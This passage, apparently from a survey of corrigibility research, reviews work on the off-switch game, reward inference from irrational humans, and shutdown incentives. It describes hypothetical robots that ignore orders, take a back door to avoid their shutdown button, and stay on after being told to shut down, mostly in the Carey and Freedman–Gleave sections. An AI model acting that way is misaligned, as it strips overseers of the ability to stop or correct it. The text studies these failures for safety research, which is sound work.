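One reply under the forum post suggests that the robot could stay unsure about which model of the human is right. This might let it learn her irrationality along with her preferences, but not always from her requests alone. Suppose Robbie allows for two possibilities: Harriet wants the aisle and asks for what she wants 80% of the time, or she wants the window but mistakenly asks for the aisle 80% of the time. Both predict the same requests, so seeing more of them wouldn't help Robbie tell which is true.

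Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. So even a robot that knows everything she would ever do can't tell what she wants unless it assumes something about her planner. Whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function consistent with her behaviour is at least half the worst possible loss.

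Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and find that this doesn't help. Three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour for any reward function.
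- She is perfectly rational, and wants to do exactly what she does at every moment.
- She wants the opposite of what she does at every moment, and always picks the worst action.

A sensible account of her preferences and biases is also about as simple as one that reverses them all. The authors conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, since it has to describe each bias in detail.

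A robot can be extremely unsure about a person's preferences and still have no incentive to defer to her, because it is equally unsure what her answers mean. Suppose Robbie gives equal weight to the two mirror-image accounts of Harriet and proposes to book an aisle seat. She would approve 80% of the time under either account, so her answer gives Robbie no information about her preferences. Acting, deferring and switching off are all worth 0 on average, and Δ is zero. If Robbie had the slightest independent reason to favour the booking, it would book without asking.

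The off-switch game avoids this by assuming that she is more likely to approve an action when it is good for her. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because no amount of observation can establish them. They don't think their result is a reason to despair. People constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that a designer could try to build into a robot. One modest assumption is that a person who lunges for the switch probably wants the robot off, though as Neth's example showed, this won't by itself make a confident robot defer.

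### How far a small error can spread

Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about how close a robot would be to human values when it stopped learning. Research on reward inference is relevant because it examines how wrong the robot's conclusion can be if its model of the human is only slightly wrong.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show that when actions vary continuously, for any set of observations there is a possible human who behaves almost exactly as the robot's model predicts, but whose preferences the robot gets badly wrong. They construct this human by adjusting her behaviour at precisely the actions the robot happened to observe, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

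They then prove a reassuring result for more regular behaviour. Roughly, behaviour is regular if, once a shift in someone's preferences has made an option less attractive to her, a further shift in the same direction never makes it more attractive. In that case, the expected squared error in the robot's estimate is at most a constant times the gap between her real behaviour and the model, so the limit on the error shrinks with the gap.

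In three simulated grids where a move went astray 30% of the time, the researchers tested humans who underestimated this risk and humans who cared too much about immediate rewards. They also collected data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the robot's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards these real players, the robot got steadily better at estimating where they wanted to land. This is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number, the position of the pad.

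Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion in two papers. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers a robot that has unlimited data and assumes noisy rationality. Even if that assumption is wrong, the robot learns the best course of action as long as the human takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. Someone who is only careless meets this condition, but Harriet with her seat letters does not. The robot is guaranteed to rank all the other courses of action correctly only if its sole mistake is the value of β. A robot that assumes perfect rationality has no such guarantee if its model of the human is wrong in any way.

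Deference depends on the gains and losses, G and L, and a robot that knows only which action is best can misjudge both. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds a similar limit when the human is still learning a task. If the robot assumes only that her average shortfall disappears with practice, it can work out which action she prefers in each situation but nothing more about her preferences.

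Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in the inferred reward function on a scale where 0 means that it ranks every course of action as the true one does and 1 means that it ranks them in reverse. They prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about either the human's discount factor (how much she values a reward one step later) or how she thinks the world works can produce an error of at least 0.5.

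The discount factor can matter this much when large gains and losses nearly cancel. Suppose Harriet can pay 985 today for something worth 1,000 to her tomorrow. The purchase gains her 5 if her discount factor is 0.99 and loses her 5 if it is 0.98. If she buys it and Robbie assumes 0.98, Robbie must conclude either that she made a mistake or that the thing is worth more than 1,000 to her. The proof uses reward functions in which much larger amounts nearly cancel in this way.

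Hong and colleagues also show that, for discount factors, the error grows only in proportion to the mistake. The two results are compatible because the constant of proportionality can be very large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, their formula limits the gap in behaviour to 500, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. Skalse and Abate add that Hong's measure of error can be tiny for two reward functions that rank everything in opposite orders.

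Their own measure has a weakness too, because it ignores how much is at stake and so treats the reversal of a trivial preference as a complete failure. This matters for another of their theorems, which says that a tiny change in observed behaviour can almost reverse the inferred preferences. Someone who barely cares which option she gets chooses almost at random, so a small error about her behaviour can reverse the preference the robot infers, but she loses little if the robot gets it wrong.

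These worst cases show that a nearly correct model of the human doesn't guarantee nearly correct values. They don't show how often a robot would go badly wrong, and neither Hong's experiments nor Skalse and Abate's theorems include an off switch. The worst cases support Yudkowsky's claim that a robot could finish learning with values far from what people want, but they don't support his expectation that this would happen.

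### Correcting for bias

Some researchers try to give the robot outside information about human error. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting people's behaviour on tasks where the reward is known and training a system to infer reward from behaviour. The known rewards supply the assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary. The method then assumes that people err in the same way on tasks where the reward is unknown.

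*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Companies that train these models on people's choices between two answers usually assume the same amount of noise in every judgement. In this paper, a second language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced each judgement. A judgement that looks biased then counts for less in training, as though β were higher for that judgement alone.

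They tested the method on questions with known answers about biases such as the gambler's fallacy. In the main experiments, the simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. Models trained with the method chose the unbiased answer more often than those trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. For some biases the detector tended to get the preference backwards, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to decide whether to reverse its output. They needed labels because no amount of unlabelled behaviour can distinguish a preference from its opposite.

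Horter and colleagues did not study shutdown, where the same method could help or harm. A robot with a good detector would learn less from an off-switch press made in panic than from a considered one. But if the detector misclassified reasonable caution as a bias, the robot would discount the presses that mattered most, along with the user's complaints about this.

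## Robots with a wrong reward function or prior

A robot can know exactly how reliable its owner's orders are and still ignore them if a programmer made a mistake in its reward function. Carey built a series of small games around one such mistake, a plus sign in place of a minus. The games test whether a robot that learns what people want would still let them shut it down when part of its code was wrong.

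Carey released the paper in 2017, while he was at MIRI. By the time he published it in 2018, at a conference on AI, ethics and society, he worked for a company called Ought. The two versions make the same argument in almost the same words. The conference version gives each game its own diagram instead of a panel in a larger one, but the text still refers to panels "(c-d)".

### One wrong sign

The robot chooses between a safe path, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. For example, Robbie the robot can serve Harriet either rice or a peanut stew. She slightly prefers the stew unless she is allergic to peanuts (θ = 1).

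There is a 90% chance that Robbie has the right formula. Otherwise, a sign error has given it 2 + 52θ. A faulty Robbie still doesn't know whether Harriet has an allergy, but it believes the stew is worth 2 to her if she doesn't and 54 if she does.

The rest of the game follows the supervision setting of Milli and colleagues, where Robbie hears Harriet's order and then decides for itself what to do. Robbie assumes that Harriet names the best action at least 99% of the time and otherwise picks one at random.

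Robbie makes the right choice when it uses the right formula. It should serve the stew only if the chance of an allergy is below 1 in 52, or about 1.9%. An order for stew lowers that chance from 50% to at most 0.5%, so Robbie serves it. An order for rice raises the chance to at least 99.5%, so Robbie serves rice.

A faulty Robbie values the rice at 1 and the stew at 2 or more, whatever θ is. It therefore thinks Harriet would order rice only by mistake, and that she would make this mistake equally often with or without an allergy. So it learns nothing about θ from an order for rice, and still values the stew at 28, the average of 2 and 54. Other evidence about θ wouldn't help either. If Robbie learned from her medical records that she was allergic, it would raise its value for the stew to 54.

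This is an extreme case of a result that Milli and colleagues had already proved. A robot of this kind follows an order only if the ordered action is best under some θ in its model. They warned that if the model is wrong, the "autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret".

Five per cent of the time, a faulty Robbie serves the stew to an allergic Harriet, who loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5 over all cases. The other 95% of cases add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the game's value to her is negative whatever she orders. If she always orders the dish she wants, the value is −1.05. A robot that simply obeyed her would be worth 1.5, so Robbie's autonomy advantage, A, is −1.05 − 1.5 = −2.55.

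### A button that the robot can ignore or avoid

Carey then adds a shutdown button and tries several ways of making it work. The table shows the most Harriet can expect in each game, given Carey's payoffs, and which conditions from *Corrigibility* the robot breaks.

| Game | What a faulty Robbie does if Harriet is allergic | Most that Harriet can expect | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbie may ignore the button | Serves the stew | −1.05 | Shutting down on request |
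| Robbie must obey the button | Shuts down | 1.45 | None |
| Robbie must obey the button but can avoid it | Avoids the button and serves the stew | −1.05 | Not preventing a press; building only obedient successors |
| The same, with a reward of 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, as it would with the right formula | 0 | Not causing a press |
| The same, with compensation for shutting down, if avoiding the button costs 0.01 | Shuts down | 0.9 or more | None |
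| The same, with compensation for shutting down, if avoiding the button pays 0.01 | Avoids the button and serves the stew | −1.05 | Not preventing a press; building only obedient successors |

The button works at only one point on the risky path, such as the hall between the kitchen and the dining room in Harriet's house. Shutting down there is worth 0 to her. If Robbie may choose whether to comply, the button changes nothing, because a faulty Robbie compares 0 for shutting down with at least 2 for the stew and carries on, for the same reason that it ignored her order for rice.

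Next, Carey hard-codes the robot to shut down whenever the human tells it to. Harriet can now order rice every time and then order a shutdown. If Robbie has the right formula, it serves the rice, which is worth 1. If it has the wrong one, it carries the stew into the hall and stops, which is worth 0. The average is 0.9, but she can raise it to 1.45 by ordering the stew when she wants it, which is nearly as good as a robot that always obeys.

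The hard-coded rule works only if Robbie goes into the hall. A faulty Robbie does so because it doesn't expect Harriet to stop it. But if Carey adds a route that avoids the button, such as a back door, the faulty robot takes it. By its own estimate, a press would leave it 28 worse off, and it expects a mistaken press at most once in 400 visits to the hall. Avoiding the hall is therefore worth at most 0.07 to it, which is enough because the back door has no downside. If Robbie could predict Harriet's behaviour correctly, it would have a much stronger reason to avoid her, because it would know that she presses the button whenever she is allergic, which would leave it 27 worse off on average.

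With the right formula, Robbie would use the hall, where Harriet could stop the robot. After she orders stew, there is still a small chance that she misspoke and is allergic to it. Robbie would calculate that the expected benefit of letting her correct that mistake is at least thirty times the expected harm from her occasional mistaken presses of the button. So only a robot with the wrong formula, which is the one that needs a button, would choose the back door.

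Carey also counts the detour as a failure to build obedient successors. A robot that can avoid its button is much like one that can remove the parts it needs to shut down.

Clark points out that even an agent that treats overrides purely as a drawback has an incentive to act against them only if it has a way to make them less likely whose benefits outweigh its downsides. The hard-coded Robbie had no such option until Carey added the back door.

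### Paying the robot to shut down

If a robot loses by shutting down, its designers could try to make up the loss. Carey first gives the robot a reward of 100 for shutting down, although this is still worth nothing to the human. A faulty Robbie then goes to the hall and switches itself off, but so does a Robbie with the right formula, and Harriet gets no dinner.

A smaller reward wouldn't solve this, because the reward would have to exceed 28 to draw a faulty Robbie away from the stew but stay below 1 to keep a sound Robbie from abandoning the rice.

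Carey's more careful scheme uses *utility indifference*, the idea behind the balanced reward in *Corrigibility*. If the robot shuts down in the hall, it receives the reward it would have expected from carrying on. A faulty Robbie therefore loses nothing when the button is pressed, and even a small difference in reward between the routes decides which one it takes. If using the back door lowers its reward by 0.01, Robbie uses the hall, where Harriet can stop it. Robbie uses the back door and serves her the stew if that route raises its reward by 0.01. Carey thinks the second case is as realistic as the first, since a robot might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources.

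Compensation also removes a sound robot's reason to prefer the hall. Suppose Harriet misspoke, so Robbie is carrying her a stew she is allergic to. Stopping Robbie saves her 50, but under this scheme Robbie counts the loss of 50 even if she stops it. Even a sound Robbie will therefore take the back door for a gain of 0.01.

The designers could instead set the compensation equal to the reward the robot would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether, including the extra 0.01. The robot would then be indifferent, so its reward function would not determine what it did. Carey considers letting the human break such ties. But the robot would be indifferent wherever it could shut down, and whenever its actions affected the chance of shutdown, so it would defer to the human nearly all the time. Giving it autonomy would then have little point, and Carey leaves the problem unsolved.

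Dylan Hadfield-Menell discussed the same idea on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that indifference is the solution you get if you assume the agent can learn nothing more about utility. A faulty Robbie is effectively in this position because, although it can still learn about θ, nothing it learns would make it prefer the rice.

Carey and Everitt describe a partial improvement from 2016 called *causal indifference*, which evaluates the robot's plans as though something outside the robot's control had set the human's instruction. This gives the robot a reason to be ready for shutdown and to avoid building successors that resist shutdown, but no reason to keep the human properly informed.

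### Which premise fails

The theorem that A is never negative assumes that the robot has the correct posterior over θ. The off-switch theorem similarly assumes that the robot's belief about U matches the distribution from which U is drawn. Carey says that these results rely on strong assumptions about the robot's rationality. "Rationality" is a slightly odd word here, because the faulty robot reasons correctly from a wrong formula.

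The formula for Δ, the incentive to defer, also holds for the faulty robot. Every value the robot considers possible for the stew is positive, so it sees no harm that Harriet's veto could prevent. If Robbie believed that she never made mistakes, Δ would be zero. But Robbie would then consider an order for rice impossible, and the standard rule for updating beliefs doesn't define how to update on an event with probability zero. Carey's robot allows for occasional human mistakes, so it can explain any order it disagrees with as a mistake.

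According to Carey, trivial changes to the games would make a wrong prior cause the same failures, and wrong discount rates can cause related problems. Suppose Robbie has the right formula but starts out believing peanut allergies are rarer than 1 in 10,000. If it also thinks Harriet names a random dish 1% of the time, it would serve the stew even after she ordered rice. If she ordered rice again, Robbie would usually change its mind, unless its prior had ruled out allergies altogether.

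Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, draws the same distinction. He says Bayesian inference can normally recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one that excludes the truth. The sign error excludes the truth because no value of θ makes the stew harmful under the faulty formula.

### Would a broader prior help?

One reply is that the robot should never have been so sure of its formula. In Carey's game, if a faulty Robbie gave the correct formula a probability of just over 0.5%, a single order for rice would lead it to serve rice.

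Hadfield-Menell and several colleagues have developed *inverse reward design*, a way to give robots this kind of doubt. The robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what she wanted in the places where she tested it, and trusts it less elsewhere. In Hadfield-Menell's example, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt paths and never thinks about lava. A different reward for lava would not have changed the results of those tests, so when the robot encounters lava in Hawaii, it has good reason to distrust the reward it was given for it.

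This could help Robbie if its designers had tested it only on people without allergies. Both formulas would have passed those tests, so Robbie should treat both as possible, and it would then obey an order for rice. But if the two formulas are equally likely and so are the two values of θ, the stew might be worth −50, 2, 2 or 54. The average is 2, so without an order Robbie would still serve the stew despite its doubt.

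Hadfield-Menell acknowledges that a robot that maximises average reward will behave much as it would if it had no doubt about the reward function. He therefore makes the robot averse to risk as well, but found that the designer must then also correctly specify what the robot should do when it is very unsure, because the robot cannot work this out for itself.

Carey doubts that designers can make the prior broad enough. To be safe, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so programmers would have to use shortcuts. These would have to be free of bugs and misunderstandings, and let the robot learn what matters in every future situation where its values might turn out to be wrong.

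Hadfield-Menell also worries about what a prior leaves out. He thinks many failures of AI systems come from missing features, and gives the example of Facebook, which measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it. A larger set of possible reward functions makes such omissions less likely, but people must then supply more information before the system becomes useful.

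A broader prior also protects only against mistakes in the hypotheses. Suppose Robbie considers thousands of formulas, including the right one, but the sign error is in the code that compares dishes. Robbie would then choose the dish it believed was worse, and it would do so more reliably the better it understood Harriet. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* makes the related point that although an assistance game lets people correct the robot's beliefs about its objective, ideally they could also correct how it forms them.

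Researchers have not yet worked out how much results in the off-switch game depend on the prior. In 2025, Benavoli and colleagues still listed this as a question for future work.

### How far the Berkeley authors disagree

The Berkeley authors do not seem to have published a direct reply to Carey, and they may have found little to dispute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already said they planned to study misspecified models. A co-author of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* believes the Berkeley authors never thought assistance games solved corrigibility under the conditions Carey introduced.

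The closest thing to a reply is in the AXRP interview, where Filan said he was nervous about "calculated deference", in which the robot weighs the human's wish to stop it against its own confidence. If the robot is wrong about what people want, its calculation will be wrong too. He would prefer a robot that does as he asks, even when it thinks this is a bad idea.

Hadfield-Menell answered that the right choice depends on how well the designers have identified what matters. If they have done this well, as he thinks they roughly have for self-driving cars, calculated deference is better. If they haven't, the robot should defer unconditionally, at least for a long initial period. This advice is sensible, but it relies on the designers knowing how well they have done, and a team that had overlooked a sign error would probably think its formula was correct.

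Later in the interview, he said the designers wouldn't need an off switch if they had set up the robot's learning correctly and it had truly resolved its uncertainty. But he thinks it is probably a mistake to build systems that end up behaving like perfectly rational agents. Carey's view is similar.

### Are the examples fair?

The same co-author of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* accepts that misspecification is a problem, but adds that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. Some methods are more fragile than others, though. In Carey's game, one wrong sign makes the robot dangerous and also makes it disregard the button that people would use to stop it.

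A separate button can also fail, but usually for reasons unrelated to the robot's errors. Suppose Robbie cannot override the button, but the button fails one time in ten, whether or not there is a sign error. Harriet's expected payoff is still 1.2, compared with −1.05 if Robbie decides whether to obey.

Another objection is that Carey chose his numbers to produce a bad result. If *q* is the chance of a sign error, the game without a button is worth 1.5 − 25.5*q* to Harriet. This is positive if *q* is below 5.9%, and if *q* is below 2% she does better with the robot than by eating rice every night. But the stakes matter just as much. With a 1% chance of a sign error, the value would be negative if she could lose 300 from the stew instead of 50.

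Many errors would also be harmless. If a programmer had typed 26 or 104 instead of 52, Robbie would serve the same dishes. An error is dangerous when it leaves the robot with no plausible hypothesis under which the right action is best. Carey's games prove that the theorems' guarantees can fail because of such errors, but they don't show how common the errors are.

Miscommunication can reverse a robot's goal, as a typing mistake can. Hadfield-Menell describes a person who conveys her preferences to a robot through an arbitrary code, such as a sequence of moves in a maze. The code can convey a great deal, but if the robot's version differs slightly from hers, the robot may minimise her utility. A robot that assumes only that people roughly do what they want learns less, but its mistakes are less likely to be so extreme.

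### A robot that cannot tell two actions apart

Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether it would have done so anyway. This should catch Carey's sign error. If Harriet is allergic, she orders rice night after night. A Robbie with the sign error finds that it would have refused every time, concludes that something is wrong with its model, and keeps obeying.

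Carey uses a different fault to show that the check can fail. At every step the human orders the better of two actions, but the robot's code treats both as a single action and always carries out the worse one. To the robot, the human's orders always match its predictions, so it passes the check with a perfect score and keeps taking the worse action, with no limit on the eventual loss. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore requests to stop.

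Failing the check wouldn't have helped, because a robot with this fault would do the wrong thing even while trying to obey. Carey's example is therefore a problem for any safeguard that relies on the robot's understanding of its orders, including plain obedience. A trial period would still help the people watching, because they would see the robot do the wrong thing the first time they gave the order.

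### A separate shutdown module

Carey concludes that a shutdown button should not depend on the parts of the robot that may have failed. People need the button as a last resort, when they think the system is malfunctioning and it has already refused their suggestions. Something in the robot must still work for the button to have any effect, but the button shouldn't require the robot's prior, reward function and way of classifying actions to all be free of critical errors.

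He proposes a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands, with code that engineers could ideally verify rigorously. The system around it should meet three requirements:

1. The module can override the robot's actions.
2. The robot has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The robot has some small incentive to keep the module.

All three should hold even if the reward function, the prior or the robot's list of available actions is wrong. MIRI argues in *New paper*, its announcement of Carey's work, that even a system that learns its utility function needs further lines of defence, and hopes a modular design can provide them.

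The first requirement is the easiest, and the hard-coded rule in Carey's games already meets it. The other two concern the robot's incentives, which come from a reward function that may be wrong. In the games with compensation, a difference of 0.01 in either direction determined whether the button worked. Verification could prove that the module will stop the robot when a command arrives, but not that the robot will stay where commands can reach it.

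Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe a system that meets all three requirements as an assistance game, but he doesn't construct one. Six years after the first version of his paper, Carey and Everitt wrote that no algorithm yet gave a system an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach, arguing that a small set of utilities is enough to guarantee corrigibility in a one-round off-switch game. The game is adapted from a version by Garber and colleagues in which neither player sees the whole situation. The paper defines the switch as functional if the robot would actually be shut down after waiting and hearing the human say "off". A robot that placed enough value on a functional switch would have the incentive that Carey's third requirement calls for. Programmers would still have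 to get these utilities right, including their signs, but this is a much smaller task than getting every human preference right.

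## Repeated rounds, costly questions and private information

A robot with the right reward function and an accurate model of the human can still have reason to avoid its off switch. The first theorem also assumes that the robot makes only one proposal, that asking costs nothing, and that the human knows everything the robot knows. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave examined repetition, human error and the cost of questions in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, which they posted on the forum LessWrong in 2022. At Russell's centre in Berkeley, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave the robot information that the human lacks. Their paper also goes by the title *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*

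### A hundred rounds

In Freedman and Gleave's version of the game, the robot has several possible actions and plays many rounds. In each round it can act, propose an action, do nothing, or switch itself off, which ends the game. The human cannot force it to stop. If she tells it to shut down, it can stay on and do nothing for the rest of the round.

Their example has 100 rounds and two actions, *a* and *b*. Each use of *a* is worth −1 and each use of *b* is worth 1, but the robot doesn't know this. It proposes *a*, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would obey, because it has learned that *a* is not worth doing. Here it has 99 rounds left, and *b* might be good. If it proposes *b* in the second round and she approves, it can earn 99. If she rejects *b* too, it has lost nothing. The robot therefore stays on, however unlikely it thinks *b* is to be good.

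This is less alarming than it sounds, because the human can't reject *a* without ordering a shutdown. The robot therefore learns nothing about *b* from her order, and she would be 99 worse off if it obeyed. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving her a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but lets the robot stay on. A rational human who knows that *b* is good will now say "wait". If she says "shut down" instead, the robot can conclude that none of its actions is worth doing, so it has no reason to stay on.

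However, even rare human errors can undo this repair. Suppose the robot thinks *b* is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 a round, and the human confuses "wait" with "shut down" 1% of the time and misjudges *b* equally often when the robot proposes it. After an order to shut down, the robot still assigns a 1% chance to *b* being good. It could propose *b* in each of the next two rounds and start using it only if she approved both times. That plan is worth about 0.95 on average and shutting down is worth 0, so the robot stays on. In this example, any error rate above zero keeps the robot on as long as questions are free.

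The human must also know about *b*. If the robot has thought of an action she has never considered, her order to shut down can't take that action into account, and the robot may realise this.

### Judging whole plans and single steps

The robot can turn a long game back into a one-round game by proposing a plan that specifies what it will do in every round after every possible answer. The human then approves the plan or tells the robot to shut down. If she judged plans perfectly, the theorem would apply again.

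But people are bad at judging long, complicated plans. Freedman and Gleave expect a person's error rate to grow with the length of the plan, which would make the robot more and more willing to ignore her. If she judged each step correctly 99% of the time, and one misjudged step made her whole answer wrong, she would be wrong about 10% of ten-step plans and 63% of hundred-step plans. The Robbie who thought a hotel booking was worth between −40 and 60 would stop deferring to her at 37 steps, where her error rate passes the limit of 30.8%.

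As a workaround, the human can approve only plans in which the robot asks again before every small action. She can tell from the plan whether it does, and she then has to judge only one simple step at a time.

A commenter under the post doubted that this would be safe, even if her attention were unlimited. The commenter gave the deliberately silly example of asking people to approve each bit that a computer sends over the internet. Each decision would be as simple as possible, but a person approving bits one at a time would have no idea what the whole message did. If the machine understood the consequences better than she did, her approval would mean very little.

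Freedman agreed, and added that nobody has a general method for choosing the right scale. The original paper on assistance games treats "make paperclips" as a single action, but a designer could also have chosen "construct and operate a paperclip factory" or "bend this piece of wire". People find "make paperclips" the most natural of the three, but she thinks explaining why, and finding the natural scale for a new task, are unsolved problems. People have trouble judging long plans, because they contain so much, and very short steps, because their effects lie outside them. Some tasks may have no scale at which a person judges well.

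### The price of a question

Asking before every step also takes up a lot of the human's time. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that does this. Before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a sofa cushion, it asks whether it should shut off. The robot would never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless.

A question is worthwhile only if it costs less than Δ, which was 8 for Robbie's first hotel booking. If Robbie split that booking into 20 steps and asked a question costing 0.5 at each one, the questions would cost 10 in total, and Robbie would do better to book without asking. A single question about the whole booking would have a net value of 7.5, but Harriet would have to judge the whole booking at once.

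Even a small cost can stop a confident robot from asking. The Robbie who expected the booking to be worth between −10 and 90 gained only 0.5 from a perfectly reliable answer, so it would not ask if a question cost 0.6. A robot that learns its owner's tastes will therefore ask less often over time, even if she never makes a mistake. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) studied a many-round game in which asking and overseeing both have a cost. They found that always asking and never asking were both worse than asking at the risky steps.

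Question costs can also make a robot more willing to shut down. In the hundred-round example with a 1% error rate, the robot ignored the order because it could ask about *b* for free. If each question had cost 1, the robot would have shut down, because even certainty about *b* would have been worth only 0.99.

### Corrigibility as a matter of degree

In the original game, a robot that acts without asking counts as having bypassed its off switch. Freedman and Gleave find this classification too coarse for a robot that skips the question only because it is fairly sure of the answer. Such a robot still values the human's opinion and would shut down if she told it to.

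They also noticed that the robots in their examples fail fairly mildly. A robot that ignores an order to shut down usually pauses and looks for more information, and is unlikely to take the action the human rejected. They suggest that corrigibility "may fail gracefully", and that researchers should perhaps treat it as a spectrum and try to define how much of it is enough.

In the comments, Gleave questioned whether strict corrigibility is attainable or even desirable. He preferred an assistant that asked only when it was truly uncertain, provided its uncertainty was well calibrated. He thought people need some mixture of maximising reward and avoiding serious mistakes when the model is wrong, and that there was no good theory of how to combine them. The commenter who had raised the bits example accepted the idea of a spectrum but doubted that slightly modified assistance games belong near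 its corrigible end. Freedman replied that she had meant only some of the behaviours in the post, such as pausing instead of shutting down at once.

The case for graceful failure is weaker than the examples suggest. The hundred-round robot gives up *a* because it believes the human when she rejects *a*, whereas Carey's robot with the sign error did not believe her and carried on. A robot therefore fails gracefully only if its model is good enough for her objection to change its decision. Pausing is also a poor substitute for shutdown if the owner wants the robot off because she no longer trusts it.

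### A robot that sees what the human cannot

The partially observable game keeps the robot's three moves. Before the robot moves, chance selects a state of the world, and the robot and the human each receive some evidence about it. At the end, both receive a payoff that depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead. The state includes the human's preferences, which she can know without knowing other facts that matter.

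Garber and colleagues keep the other assumptions favourable. The human is rational, the two players want the same thing, asking is free, there is one round, and both understand the rules. The researchers then look for the best pair of policies, meaning the plan the players would choose if they could agree in advance how each would respond to every piece of evidence.

In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Call them Harriet and Robbie. Harriet's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. Robbie has obtained a piece of code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only Robbie knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Doing nothing is worth 0, and running the code has the following payoffs:

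| Harriet's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose Robbie always asks. Harriet can't tell which code she is approving. On version 1.0, approval is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she approves. The code therefore runs only in the bottom row, and the average payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Robbie and Harriet can do better if Robbie runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is worth 1 on average. When Robbie asks, Harriet knows that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. Those decisions are worth 2.5 on average. Each kind of code turns up half the time, so the plan is worth 1.75, more than any other plan.

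Robbie thus correctly bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time. If he asked about legacy code, Harriet would block it on version 1.0, where it would help, and approve it on version 2.0, where it would do harm. Given her policy, Robbie's Δ is −1.5 for legacy code and 2.5 for modern code.

If Robbie could tell Harriet which code it had, she could approve exactly the two good combinations. Always asking would then be worth 2, the highest possible payoff. It would work equally well for Harriet to tell Robbie her version and let it decide.

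Both solutions follow from a general result. If the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, there is a best plan in which the robot always defers. This extends the original theorem, because she needs to know only what the robot knows, not everything. If the robot knows everything relevant that the human knows, there is a best plan in which it never defers. In either case the better-informed player can decide alone, because the other could never correct a mistake. In most realistic cases each player knows something the other doesn't, since a machine may know far more than its owner about the world but less about what she wants.

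### When more information means less deference

Garber and colleagues show that telling the human more can make a robot defer to her less, even though it can always defer to a human who knows as much as it does. In a variant of the file example, Harriet may run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| Harriet's version | Code A | Code B |
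|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first Harriet sees only the first digit of her version number. The best plan is for Robbie always to ask and for Harriet to approve only on version 2.0, which is worth 1. (An appendix gives this payoff as 2/3, but the paper's own diagram has the correct figure.)

Now suppose she can see the full version number. She can approve code B on version 1.1, where it gains 3, and block it on version 1.0, where it would crash her computer. But if Robbie also asked about code A, she couldn't tell which code the question was about and would give the same answers. She would then approve code A on version 1.1 and block it on version 1.0, when she should do the reverse. Robbie does best to run code A without asking and ask only about code B. This raises the payoff to 4/3, and Robbie defers half as often as before.

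Telling Harriet more helps even if the designer requires Robbie to always ask. If she is told the full version number, always asking is worth 7/6, up from 1. Letting Robbie bypass her adds only another 1/6, and it might be reasonable to give that up for a switch that always works.

Making the robot more ignorant can also make it ask less often. In another example, an assistant decides whether to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. A novice always benefits from the fix. An expert loses 4 if there are few bugs, loses 1 if there are some, and gains 2 if there are many. An assistant that can distinguish all three cases asks unless there are many bugs. If it can't tell "some" from "many", fixing the bugs in those two cases gains an expert 0.5 on average, so it goes ahead in both and asks only when there are few bugs.

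In each example, a change in information changes which outcomes the two players can reach together. The best reachable outcome may require the robot to ask more or to ask less. Garber and his co-authors prove that both can happen but leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

### A few words can be worse than none

In the first file example, Harriet learned something merely from the fact that Robbie asked. If Robbie can also send her enough messages to describe everything it sees, it can always defer, instead of saving its questions for particular cases. Surprisingly, if it can send only a few messages, it may defer less than if it could send none.

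The example below is adapted from the paper. The robot sees which of three columns applies, the human sees which of four rows applies, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

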